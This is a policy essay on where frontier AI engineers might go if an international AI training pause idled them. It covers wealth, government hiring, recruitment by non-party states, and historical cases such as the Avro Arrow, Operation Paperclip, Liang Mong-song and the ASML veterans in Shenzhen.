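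Hardship, then, is a weak reason to expect Anthropic's engineers to sell their skills to a forbidden program, and salary is also less of a draw than usual. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that many were thinking about family homes, help for relatives and donations to charity. These plans don't suggest that they are preparing to move abroad for higher pay.

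This argument is limited because it rests on one company's shares, and recent hires or engineers at Chinese laboratories may have far less stock. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that even engineers with a great deal of stock often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Some researchers already fear that automation will soon reduce what they can charge for their expertise, and a pause announcement might persuade them to take one last large offer while they could.

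It is hard to guess how many would stop working. Anthropic's founders were probably billionaires before 2026 and kept working, but they had frontier models to build. Without that work, a long holiday becomes more appealing. An engineer who retires loses practice faster than one who moves to advertising, and she passes no expertise on to a new employer. For a pause, this is close to the best outcome, unless her skills are needed again later.

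But a wealthy retiree could also afford to continue her research illegally. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, and sixteen would cost about 5% of a $10 million fortune. A retired researcher who became bored could legally keep the chips in her garage, then use them for prohibited work. The draft proposes monitoring the employment of former frontier researchers, but this would show only that she had no job, and inspectors would have no employer to question.

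### Two canceled projects

Two earlier cancellations give some idea of what specialists do when their project ends overnight. In both cases, a government ended a large technical project, leaving thousands of skilled people, or a couple of hundred very specialized ones, to decide where to go. However, neither group was rich, and neither cancellation was part of an international agreement.

Canada canceled the Avro Arrow, an advanced fighter aircraft, on February 20, 1959. More than 14,000 employees of its maker, A.V. Roe, lost their jobs, as did about 15,000 people at subcontractors, according to the Government of Canada's *Avro Arrow*. By July the aircraft, engines, blueprints and technical data had been destroyed, leaving only what the engineers remembered.

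NASA began recruiting from Avro within hours of the cancellation. Robert Gilruth, who led the small Space Task Group that was trying to put an American into space, was struggling to find engineers willing to risk their careers on it. Discover magazine recounts that he contacted Jim Chamberlin, Avro's chief of technical design, on hearing the news. The Canadian Aviation Museum's *Avro Canada and the NASA Canadians* dates the first recruits' arrival at NASA's Langley center to around April 9, seven weeks after the cancellation. About 25 accepted the first offers, and later additions brought the total to between 31 and 33.

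Those 33 were about 0.2% of Avro's dismissed workforce, but they made up a third of the Space Task Group they joined, according to CTV News' *Meet the Canadians who helped America win the race*. They went on to work on the Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programs. Anyone tracking only the totals would have missed this move, the most important one. The recruits also came as a group from one company, which fits the evidence on investment analysts that people keep more of their ability when they move with colleagues.

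The group was originally supposed to return to Canada if conditions there improved, but that never happened. Many other Avro engineers joined American aircraft companies. The Discover Blog's *The aeronautical engineers at A.V. Roe Ltd* (2018) follows two of them, Waechter and Kuzyk, who stayed in the United States through the 1960s and came home in the early 1970s, which it describes as unusual. The historian Palmiro Campagna writes that Canada's aircraft industry never attempted such an ambitious project again. Canada had lost the ability to use the engineers as a team, even though they had stayed in practice.

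The Avro engineers left because the best aerospace work was across the border and nothing stopped them from taking it. In a pause that included both the United States and China, the most attractive foreign employers would face the same restrictions. The Avro case is a better comparison for a pause that some capable state refused to join.

Physicists at the Superconducting Super Collider had less work of the same kind to go to when Congress stopped construction of the giant particle accelerator in Texas in October 1993. Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) reports that the last of its 190 physicists with doctorates left for a new job in mid-June 1995, twenty months later. According to an estimate published in *Science* in October 1994, about half had found work outside physics.

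Their new jobs varied. Fred Gilman, the laboratory's deputy director, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Jim Dunlea joined a consulting firm and by February 1994 was working on information systems at Fidelity Investments. He told the magazine that one of his problems was "getting people to understand what you did," and it helped that the firm's president had been a physicist. John McGill, who spent his last year shutting down the laboratory's computers, got calls from employers interested in what he had learned about networks. George Yost taught himself Visual Basic and hoped for contract work.

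Dunlea's problem would be rarer for AI engineers in 2026, since banks already know of OpenAI, and they would probably find jobs faster than the physicists did. The physicists' experience is a better guide to what happens to a specialty. When half of a group leaves its field within a year, its know-how decays, and the physicists' know-how did not spread to anyone dangerous because Fidelity had no use for detector design. Most graduate students had never worked on the collider, but The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives* describes them as depressed by the message that basic science mattered less and by the loss of future jobs. A training pause would similarly discourage students from learning to train large models, and after several years this might reduce know-how more than the engineers' departures would.

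Finding new uses for the site was much less successful than finding new work for its people. Officials collected 30 or 40 ideas and reviewed nine, but there was no money to carry them out, and Texas eventually dropped even a planned cancer treatment center. AI clusters would be easier to reuse, because a data center built for training can also run existing models.

### How many places there would be

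Nobody has surveyed employers about how many idled engineers they would hire, so any total rests on assumptions. The following estimate assumes that all 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would be affected, which overstates the problem because some already do permitted work.

| Destination | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present employer | 2,000 | 3,500 | 40% to 70% stay, on serving, products or safety |
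| Large cloud and advertising companies | 400 | 1,200 | Four companies each hire 100 to 300 people from elsewhere |
| Trading, driving and robotics, drug discovery, weather | 200 | 1,000 | 40 employers hire 5 each, or 100 hire 10 each |
| Permitted start-ups | 200 | 1,000 | 20 firms employ 10 each, or 50 employ 20 each |
| **Total jobs** | **2,800** | **6,700** | |
| Stop working | 250 | 1,000 | 5% to 20% |

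In the low case, 1,950 engineers would be left over, while in the high case there would be more jobs than engineers. An outcome nearer the high case seems more likely after a year or two, because the employers are rich and the number of engineers is small. The low case reasonably describes the first six months, when companies would be working out what the agreement allowed and some contracts might forbid moves to competitors. Governments could support some of the engineers left over in that period by paying for temporary positions.

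The first row matters most because every ten percentage points of staff that the AI companies keep is 500 people, as many as a hundred employers in the smaller industries would hire if each took five. The companies best able to keep their staff would decide whether to do so in the first weeks, under pressure from shareholders and without knowing how long the pause would last.

Automation could lower all of these numbers. A cloud company whose agents already do much of the monitoring and coding may not want 300 more engineers, however gifted. Engineers with the most general skills would be affected first, since a bank or carmaker can now get competent code without hiring anyone.

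Even the high case treats all jobs as equivalent. A pretraining researcher who moved to a weather center would appear in the table as employed, and she might be content there. But if she had joined a frontier laboratory to work on the world's largest models, no permitted employer could offer her that work at any salary. If David Luan is right that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to lead a frontier project, they would make up less than 3% of the 5,000, which is smaller than the rounding in any of these estimates.

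## Would defense and intelligence agencies hire them?

A defense agency could offer pretraining researchers work on another frontier training run, which no company could legally offer during the pause, but only if the agreement exempted militaries. Without an exemption, agencies would mostly want people to test models, protect networks and fit existing AI into military systems. Judging by their record, they would also hire slowly.

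### Ways into government work

The largest American recruiting program is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, launched in December 2025. It aims to place about 1,000 engineers a year in federal agencies for one or two years each. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the program plans to hire mostly people early in their careers and to borrow managers from about thirty partner companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Earlier programs were much smaller; the previous administration's AI Talent Surge, for example, hired about 250 people in a year.

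Agencies had hired roughly 200 Tech Force engineers by May 2026, but only 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The program added about 90 people a month over those last five months, and at that pace it would need nearly five years to take in 5,000 idled engineers. Much of the work is modernizing old government computer systems, which would use little of what a frontier engineer knows.

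The Pentagon plans to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI and data systems through its own branch, War Force, according to *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026). *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) describes the recruits as young people serving for two years.

The military reserves take people with more seniority, but only a few. In June 2025 the Army Reserve created Detachment 201, a unit of part-time officers from the technology industry. Its first four members included executives from Meta and OpenAI. *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit* (Sampson, 2026) reports that three more joined a year later. The Navy Reserve began a national search for similar recruits that same month, according to *Navy Launches Recruitment Drive for Commercial Technology Experts* (Jamison, 2026).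 Reservists keep their ordinary jobs, so these units would employ almost nobody during a pause. But they would give the military contacts who know which engineers are worth recruiting.

Contracts could employ far more people than any of these programs. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At $1 million per engineer, one such contract at its full value would pay for 200 engineers for a year, and they would keep their employer, colleagues and salaries.

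Government AI institutes would suit evaluators best. Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff, and its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests frontier models. Both would be natural places to train inspectors during a pause.

China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, facilities and people. An engineer there could do military work without leaving a civilian laboratory, so a foreign government that counted only the military's employees would miss her.

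### What slows hiring

American security clearances normally go only to citizens. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) asserts that a large fraction of frontier researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals. It cites this as an espionage risk and calls for tighter security. If a third of the 5,000 idled engineers lacked citizenship (an assumption, since nobody publishes the figure), about 1,700 people would be ineligible for classified work. Many of them would also have family and professional ties abroad, so a government trying to prevent proliferation should worry about this group most.

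Citizens usually wait two to six months or more for a security clearance, and foreign business ties can lengthen the wait. An engineer with other offers may not wait that long. An earlier federal fellowship lost half of its finalists in an average year, and LawAI suggests that slow hiring was one reason. Agencies can shorten the wait with interim clearances, which let people start before the final decision, and they have cleared some political appointees in days.

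Tech Force advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000, a fraction of what frontier laboratories pay, but many of Anthropic's employees no longer need the money. Their shares may be a bigger obstacle than the salary. Federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect their own finances, so an engineer with $10 million in Anthropic stock might have to sell it before she could evaluate Claude, the job she would be best at. She might also have to move. One Tech Force vacancy at the Pentagon, the Office of Personnel Management's *Mission Engineer*, is in Washington and doesn't allow remote work.

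Agencies have far fewer accelerators than the AI companies. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the Livermore laboratory uses for nuclear weapons work, has about 44,500, little more than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A weapons laboratory could still violate the MIRI draft's limits with equipment it already owns. If El Capitan's chips matched H100s and worked together perfectly, the machine could reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about six hours. But a run a thousand times larger, closer to the scale of recent frontier models, would take more than eight months, so the laboratory would need the companies' data centers to keep up with the frontier.

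Some engineers would refuse military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. The company has since dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits.

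These protests concerned particular uses of AI, so they don't show that the signers would refuse every government job. Someone who would never work on an autonomous weapon might gladly help catch another country breaking a pause. Anthropic itself was soon sharing some of its most sensitive research with an intelligence agency.

### Directing engineers without hiring them

That agency was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit further research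 to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

Accounts differ on how far the companies complied. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused, but Reuters' sources, in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, say all three did, with Anthropic on hold since October and Google's research nearly at a standstill in November. If so, the companies had held back for weeks before the public knew.

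In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause or mention a request for one. They also defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Sam Altman was more deferential on a podcast the next day. He called encryption a special case and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

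The NSA apparently had a lot of influence over what some of the world's most sought-after researchers worked on without hiring them. It didn't have to match their salaries or wait for their security clearances, and they stayed near their companies' accelerators. A government could do the same during a pause by asking a company to keep a selected team together for approved work.

The NSA may soon want more formal control. Reuters' sources describe proposed rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency review significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would push most foreign nationals out of the field, including people who had made some of the discoveries, and they would take with them recent knowledge of the kind the government was trying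 to contain.

The request covered one narrow subject in which the government has an obvious interest, and it involved three companies with good reasons to cooperate. Halting all frontier training would cost them far more, and they might resist. The arrangement would worry other states even if it worked perfectly. VandeHei says the NSA's wider review of unreleased models resembles a secret regulatory regime and has rejected or pulled back several models. A Chinese official who learned that American companies had "paused" a line of research while a small team continued it in contact with the NSA would reasonably conclude that the research had moved closer to the American government.

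### Would a pause bind militaries?

Scher and colleagues don't distinguish between companies and armies in their compute limits. They want the agreement to assure every party that no other party is secretly advancing AI, which it could hardly do if the armed forces were exempt. Many governments would still want an exemption. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

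Under an agreement that covered militaries, defense agencies would compete for engineers on roughly the same terms as other permitted employers. Intelligence agencies would have one new kind of work to offer, because Scher and colleagues expect these agencies to help find hidden chips and check other states' compliance. A few hundred former frontier engineers could be very useful for this, and the work would keep their knowledge of training methods fresh without letting them practice large runs.

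If a pause exempted military work, defense agencies and their contractors would become the only lawful employers for people who wanted to keep doing frontier training, and they would no longer have to compete on pay. AI companies would probably welcome defense contracts because they would still be paying for idle accelerators. A whole pretraining team could move onto a classified project while staying at the same company. The exemption would mainly leave out engineers who lacked citizenship or objected to military work.

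Slow government hiring would do little to stop an exempt program from staffing up. Agencies couldn't absorb 5,000 people in a year, but the program wouldn't need that many. If David Luan's "sub-150" estimate is about right, it could hire all the leaders it needed in two months at Tech Force's recent pace, and contractors could supply the teams under them. Know-how would then survive in institutions designed to keep secrets while it decayed in the companies that other parties could inspect.

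The main argument for an exemption is that some states might not sign without one. Inspections of military sites could expose secrets unrelated to AI, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal. An exemption would also keep at home some experienced engineers who might otherwise move to a state outside the agreement.

But every party would receive the same exemption. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With a gap that small, neither government could ignore the other's exempt program, and each would have to guess how far the other had got. China's military-civil fusion would make this harder, because American officials could never be sure which civilian laboratories were using the military exemption. The agreement would then stop the sale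 of new frontier models while governments kept competing to build them in secret. A narrower exemption that let militaries run and adapt existing models under the same compute limits as everyone else would avoid most of this, though inspectors would still need a way to check the military's chips.

### German rocket engineers after 1945

Governments have also hired weapons engineers partly to keep them from working for a rival. In 1945 the Allies competed for the people who had built Germany's V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Wernher von Braun, the program's technical head, surrendered to American troops in May and was in the United States by September. Within about a year, roughly 120 members of his team were working for the US Army in Texas. The wider American program, later known as Paperclip, brought over more than 1,600 German specialists in various fields by 1959.

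American officers at first hoped the German engineers would help in the war against Japan. After Japan surrendered, they wanted to use German technology in their own missiles and to keep the engineers from working for the Soviet Union. Many of the engineers preferred the Americans, and they had no prospect of building rockets in occupied Germany.

The Soviet Union at first recruited German specialists with good pay and work close to home. Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance specialist, joined the Soviet side partly because the Americans would have separated him from his family. For more than a year, Soviet engineers worked beside him and other Germans in the Soviet occupation zone, reconstructing drawings and assembling missiles. Then, on October 22, 1946, Soviet forces put more than 2,000 specialists from several industries on trains to the Soviet Union in Operation Osoaviakhim. With their families,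 they numbered over 6,000.

German specialists helped the Soviets launch V-2s in 1947, and a Soviet-built copy flew the next year. After that, the Soviets kept most of the German rocket engineers on an island in a lake, away from the main design work, and sent them home in the early 1950s. The Soviets had wanted their own people to learn quickly from the Germans, and they did. The Americans kept von Braun's group together for much longer. It developed the Army's Redstone missile, helped launch the first American satellite and led the design of the Saturn V moon rocket.

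Paperclip failed to deny the Soviet Union a missile program. The Soviets never got von Braun, but in 1957 they tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile and launched the first satellite. They had capable rocket engineers of their own, captured hardware, and enough second-choice German specialists to explain it. Not having von Braun's team may have delayed them, though nobody can say by how much.

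Keeping AI engineers from rivals by hiring them would be at least as hard. A government that hired 90% of the 5,000 would still leave 500 for its rivals, more than three times Luan's figure. This strategy would work better against a small state with few experts of its own than against China. Idled engineers would also be much freer to refuse than Germans under occupation were.

Paperclip also suggests that governments break their own hiring rules when they are frightened enough. President Truman's policy excluded active Nazis, but officials rewrote security files to get around it, and the recruits included von Braun, a former SS officer. A government that feared losing its pretraining researchers could find ways to clear them within days, including some of the foreign nationals. The other parties to a pause would then see a frontier team assembling inside a defense agency, with little reason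 to believe that the agency had hired them only to keep them from working for somebody else.

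## Which states would recruit them, and how well does recruitment work?

Unless the agreement exempted militaries, only a state outside it could legally offer idled engineers another frontier training run. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft, calls the danger of engineers moving to such a state "talent flight." The team argues that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a few moving to a non-party state would strengthen its program disproportionately, while their home countries lost them. Talent flight would also worsen the other problems that non-parties cause, including governments' reluctance to give up a lead that somebody else might take.

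### Engineers without chips

The best reason to worry less also comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which says many of the problems with non-parties are "moot if they simply don't have the chips." American companies design most AI accelerators, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells those. Three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory that accelerators need. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could therefore cut off everyone else's supply, and the accelerators that non-parties already owned would gradually break down or become obsolete.

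Good engineers are worth far more to a state with a large cluster, because they multiply the computing power it already has. With 1,600 H100s, which would have cost about $50 million in 2025, a non-party could reach the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold in about a week. A run at the recent frontier, about a thousand times larger, would take the same cluster about twenty years. If recruits from a leading laboratory knew how to train three times as efficiently, it would still take almost seven years. On 100,000 H100s, the run would take about four months without the recruits and less than six weeks with them.

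Engineers can also reduce the number of chips a state needs, which weakens this reassurance. The MIRI team concedes that research in non-party states could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, though it thinks a state with few chips would need many years. Recruits who already knew the leading laboratories' methods would shorten that period. They could also build on existing models. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that Chinese companies give away models that have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). A non-party could download one and continue training it, with no cap on the amount of training.

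Data would be a smaller obstacle, since much of the training text is public and existing models can generate more. Recruits would have to rebuild the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, because laboratories keep theirs private. They would also need colleagues, so a state would gain most by recruiting a group that had already worked together.

### Who would stay outside

Nobody knows which states would refuse a pause, but the list of states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some indication of which ones dislike such agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Few people would move to North Korea for any salary, but India would be a serious candidate because so many AI engineers have family there. Russia has strong mathematicians and programmers but has trouble buying AI chips under sanctions.

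The Gulf states have the money and, increasingly, the chips. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the Strict Threshold. So a small, rich state can assemble a team capable of large training runs. However, the institute trained Falcon on up to 4,096 accelerators rented from Amazon. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would check what such clusters were doing, and Amazon could not rent them out for this purpose.

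The United Arab Emirates has since arranged to host a very large data center campus with American partners. During a pause, its leaders would have to choose between hiring idled engineers and staying on good terms with the United States, which supplies their chips. The MIRI team considers it vital that states with very large numbers of AI chips join, and expects trade pressure from Washington and Beijing to persuade most of them. If that is right, the states most attractive to engineers would also be the easiest to pressure.

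China, by contrast, has large computing clusters, experienced AI engineers and a long record of recruiting scientists from abroad, so it would be an attractive destination for engineers if an agreement left it out. The MIRI draft makes China a founding party partly for this reason.

### What recruiters offer now

China launched its Thousand Talents plan at the end of 2008, and local governments soon added their own, as *The Evolution of China’s Foreign Talent Policy* describes. The country eventually had more than 200 such programs. The branch for scientists under 40, usually called Young Thousand Talents, is the best documented. It offered recruits a starting bonus of 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and let them apply for 1 to 3 million yuan in research money, according to *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022). Applications rose from 1,035 in 2011 to 6,604 in 2017. Over that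 period the program selected 3,589 people, of whom 3,083 moved.

In 2019 the government renamed the plan and stopped publishing the names of successful applicants. Since October 2025 it has also offered the K visa, which lets young foreign science and technology graduates come without an employer's invitation. Lohn notes that China uses threats as well as money, citing Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make Chinese citizens abroad return.

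The Thousand Talents plan spent about $750 million in total on more than 7,600 scientists, or roughly $100,000 each. That would not impress engineers with millions of dollars in Anthropic stock. A state that wanted to recruit them would do better to offer a large computing cluster and permission to use it.

Britain, the European Union and Canada all announced money to recruit researchers in 2025. Britain's Global Talent Fund has £54 million to bring in 60 to 80 people, including researchers' team members. The European Union promised €500 million for 2025 to 2027 under the slogan "Choose Europe," and Canada budgeted C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. These are still plans, and they cover many fields besides AI. All three would probably join a pause that the United States and China supported. Their programs would then help keep know-how out of non-party states, because an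 engineer working on medical models in Toronto would be unavailable to those states.

The United Arab Emirates offers skilled foreigners ten-year residence permits and charges no income tax on salaries. The permit might matter more than the tax savings to an engineer whose American visa depended on her job. The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled employees, and a worker who is dismissed while holding one usually has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A pause that caused sudden dismissals would therefore push some foreign engineers out of the United States before other countries tried to recruit them.

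The people with the most valuable knowledge would also find it easiest to move. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) reports a Singapore-based analyst's view that elite researchers and founders can still cross borders despite new visa and security restrictions, while students and mid-career engineers are becoming less mobile.

### What happened to the scientists who went to China

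The most careful study of who accepts these offers is *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, Science, 2023). It covers the program's first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013, and compares the scientists who accepted with 73 who declined.

Scientists who declined offers from China's Young Thousand Talents program had stronger records than those who accepted. They had published 2.93 papers a year, against the recruits' 2.39, and 89% had faculty positions abroad, compared with 14% of the recruits. Their annual grants averaged about $30,000, against $4,400. These figures come from Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, which puts the number of recruits at 399, while Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme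 see productivity boost* gives 339. The recruits were still in about the top 15% of young scientists with Chinese surnames in the United States, but most did not yet have their own laboratory.

To measure the effect of moving, Shi and colleagues matched each recruit with a scientist of similar education and early record who had stayed in academia abroad. The recruits published 27% more papers than their matches, and 2.4 times as many as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. Adjusting for funding and team size reduced the last-author ratio to 1.4, so a good part of the recruits' success came from the money and students that China gave them. Matching can't rule out that the people who moved were more eager to run a laboratory, which would also raise this ratio.

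Ash and colleagues, who studied recruits up to 2017, found no net gain in the recruits' own output over six years. Output fell for the first three years, then recovered enough to make up the loss. The two studies used different publication databases and matching methods, and I would not rely much on either figure for a field like AI, where papers are a poor measure of skill.

 Their agreement on another point matters more here: recruits became heads of laboratories and worked with junior colleagues in China.

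Ash and colleagues also found that scholars already in the receiving departments each published about 0.6 more papers in the long run. These scholars received no extra grant money, and the gain came from recruits with foreign doctorates, so the most likely explanation is that the recruits taught them something. Counting only the engineers who relocate would miss this kind of proliferation.

A pause would change who accepts recruitment offers. In 2012, a scientist with a faculty position and a grant abroad had good reasons to turn down China's offer. A pretraining researcher during a pause would have lost the equivalent of her laboratory, so a non-party state might attract the sort of person who refused then. The state would also need accelerators to equip her.

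### Liang Mong-song and three chipmakers

The strongest evidence that one engineer can matter comes from the chip industry. Liang Mong-song spent 17 years at TSMC, where he helped develop FinFET transistors, a design that reduces wasted power. TSMC passed him over for promotion in 2006 and moved him to a project on older technology. He later testified that he felt "cheated, insulted and completely unappreciated."

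Liang Mong-song left TSMC in 2009 and became a visiting professor in South Korea. According to *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen 2015), which draws on confidential court verdicts, he taught one three-hour course a week at a corporate university inside a Samsung factory complex, and his ten students were veteran Samsung employees. TSMC had been withholding shares from him to keep him from joining a competitor. He formally joined Samsung in July 2011, two months after TSMC paid him the last of those shares. Five former TSMC colleagues went with him.

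Samsung began mass-producing FinFET chips in December 2014, at least six months before TSMC expected to. TSMC's outside experts reported that successive generations of Samsung chips increasingly resembled TSMC's. TSMC alleged that Liang had leaked trade secrets, and a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) reports that Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the ban. Samsung was already selling the chips by then.

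Liang joined SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in 2017. According to Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he brought 200 engineers from Samsung. In December 2020 he threatened to resign over another executive's appointment. He wrote to the board that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology in about three years, from 28 nanometers to 7 (smaller numbers mean denser circuits), and that an average company would have needed more than ten years.

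He had a strong incentive to overstate his achievements in that letter, and he didn't do the work alone. Samsung was already one of the world's largest chipmakers when he arrived, and SMIC's 7-nanometer work depended mostly on imported equipment and materials, according to Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020). But two companies in a row advanced unusually fast after hiring him, which is hard to attribute to luck.

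In the same letter, Liang wrote that SMIC had started on the hardest parts of the next generations, 5 and 3 nanometers, but that full development would have to wait for an EUV machine. Export controls kept ASML from selling one to China. According to DigiTimes, Liang had once claimed that SMIC's next two processes would not need EUV. He was right, and by 2026 SMIC was shipping a third version of its 7-nanometer technology without it.

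In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made this way. Its circuits are packed about as densely as those in chips made with TSMC's older N6 process, but it is more complicated and expensive to make. On some tasks, one of Apple's low-power cores did 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while using less than a quarter of the power, a gap partly due to Huawei's designs. TSMC started 7-nanometer production in 2018 and has since reached 2 nanometers.

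A recruited AI engineer would probably resemble Liang in both respects. She could save an adequately equipped laboratory years of mistakes and help it get surprisingly far with second-rate chips, but she couldn't make the chips it lacked.

### False names in Shenzhen

China has also tried to build the EUV machine it lacks, with help from former ASML engineers. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where they finished a prototype in early 2025. Starting in 2019, China offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. It especially targeted recently retired engineers born in China, since they still had the knowledge but fewer professional ties. One veteran engineer was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus.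 At the laboratory he recognized former colleagues, who were also using false names.

People familiar with the project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans. The project used a few experienced people to train many inexperienced ones. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled parts from older machines while cameras filmed each desk.

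The prototype generated EUV light but had made no working chips. The main difficulty was the optics. ASML buys its optics from the German company Zeiss, and the mirrors take months to produce. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. For comparison, ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines reached the market in 2019.

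News since then has made the project look slower. The prototype had still produced no chips in August 2026. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output of older lithography machines at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to argue that forecasts of commercial-scale Chinese EUV should start from the late 2030s, and points out that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a new EUV light source and promised to commercialize it within three to five years, but experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable machine within a decade.

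The ASML veterans knew their own machine but could not bring its thousands of suppliers. Lohn similarly argues that even with stolen designs, keeping such a machine running takes decades of experience spread across teams. Frontier training has fewer physical parts to reproduce, so AI engineers could bring a larger share of what a new employer needed. An employer that also had to make its own accelerators would face the same problem as the Shenzhen laboratory, and no state likely to stay outside the pause has China's industrial base.

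### Submarine designers in the Netherlands

A government that signs a pause could also send its own engineers abroad to preserve a forbidden skill. Germany did this after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles barred it from building or acquiring submarines, so in 1922 German shipbuilders set up a Dutch company, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), with money from the German navy. Hans Techel, who had led Krupp's submarine designers since 1907, ran its engineering staff, according to the history blog Weapons and Warfare.

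IvS designed submarines for foreign customers, who paid for much of the practice. A shipyard in Cádiz built one in 1929 and 1930 that Turkey later bought, and it was the prototype for Germany's Type I. Another, launched in Finland in 1933, was the prototype for the small Type II. In June 1935 an agreement with Britain allowed Germany to have submarines again. Eleven days later the German navy commissioned U-1, a Type II assembled from parts it had secretly prepared.

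The designers had not lost their skill after thirteen years of exile, because they had kept designing real submarines and seeing them tested at sea. The AI equivalent would be a laboratory in a non-party state, staffed largely by engineers from one party, that carried out full-scale training runs. The MIRI team worries about this kind of offshoring. It would be harder to arrange than IvS was, since Spain and Finland already had shipyards, while a non-party would need a large cluster that the coalition didn't monitor. But if it succeeded, breakout time at home could shrink to the time needed to fly the team back and reconnect the accelerators.

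### Rocket engineers in Egypt

Egypt began its rocket program around 1960 by recruiting German engineers who had worked on wartime or French rockets and had few chances to build large ones in West Germany. President Gamal Abdel Nasser's government offered them good pay and a whole program to run. Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke were among the leaders. In July 1962 Egypt test-fired several rockets and paraded others through Cairo, which alarmed Israel.

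The engineers gave Egypt rockets that flew within a few years but never a reliable guidance system, so the missiles could not hit a chosen target. Egypt lacked the specialists and industry to develop one itself. A non-party might have a similar gap if it hired reinforcement learning researchers but nobody who could keep a large cluster running.

Israel's intelligence service tried to frighten the Germans away. Heinz Krug, who bought supplies for the program, disappeared in Munich in September 1962, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory that November. The campaign became a scandal in 1963 when Swiss police arrested two agents for threatening Goercke's daughter. West German officials and companies also offered the Germans jobs at home. By the mid-1960s, most of the important engineers, including Pilz, had left Egypt.

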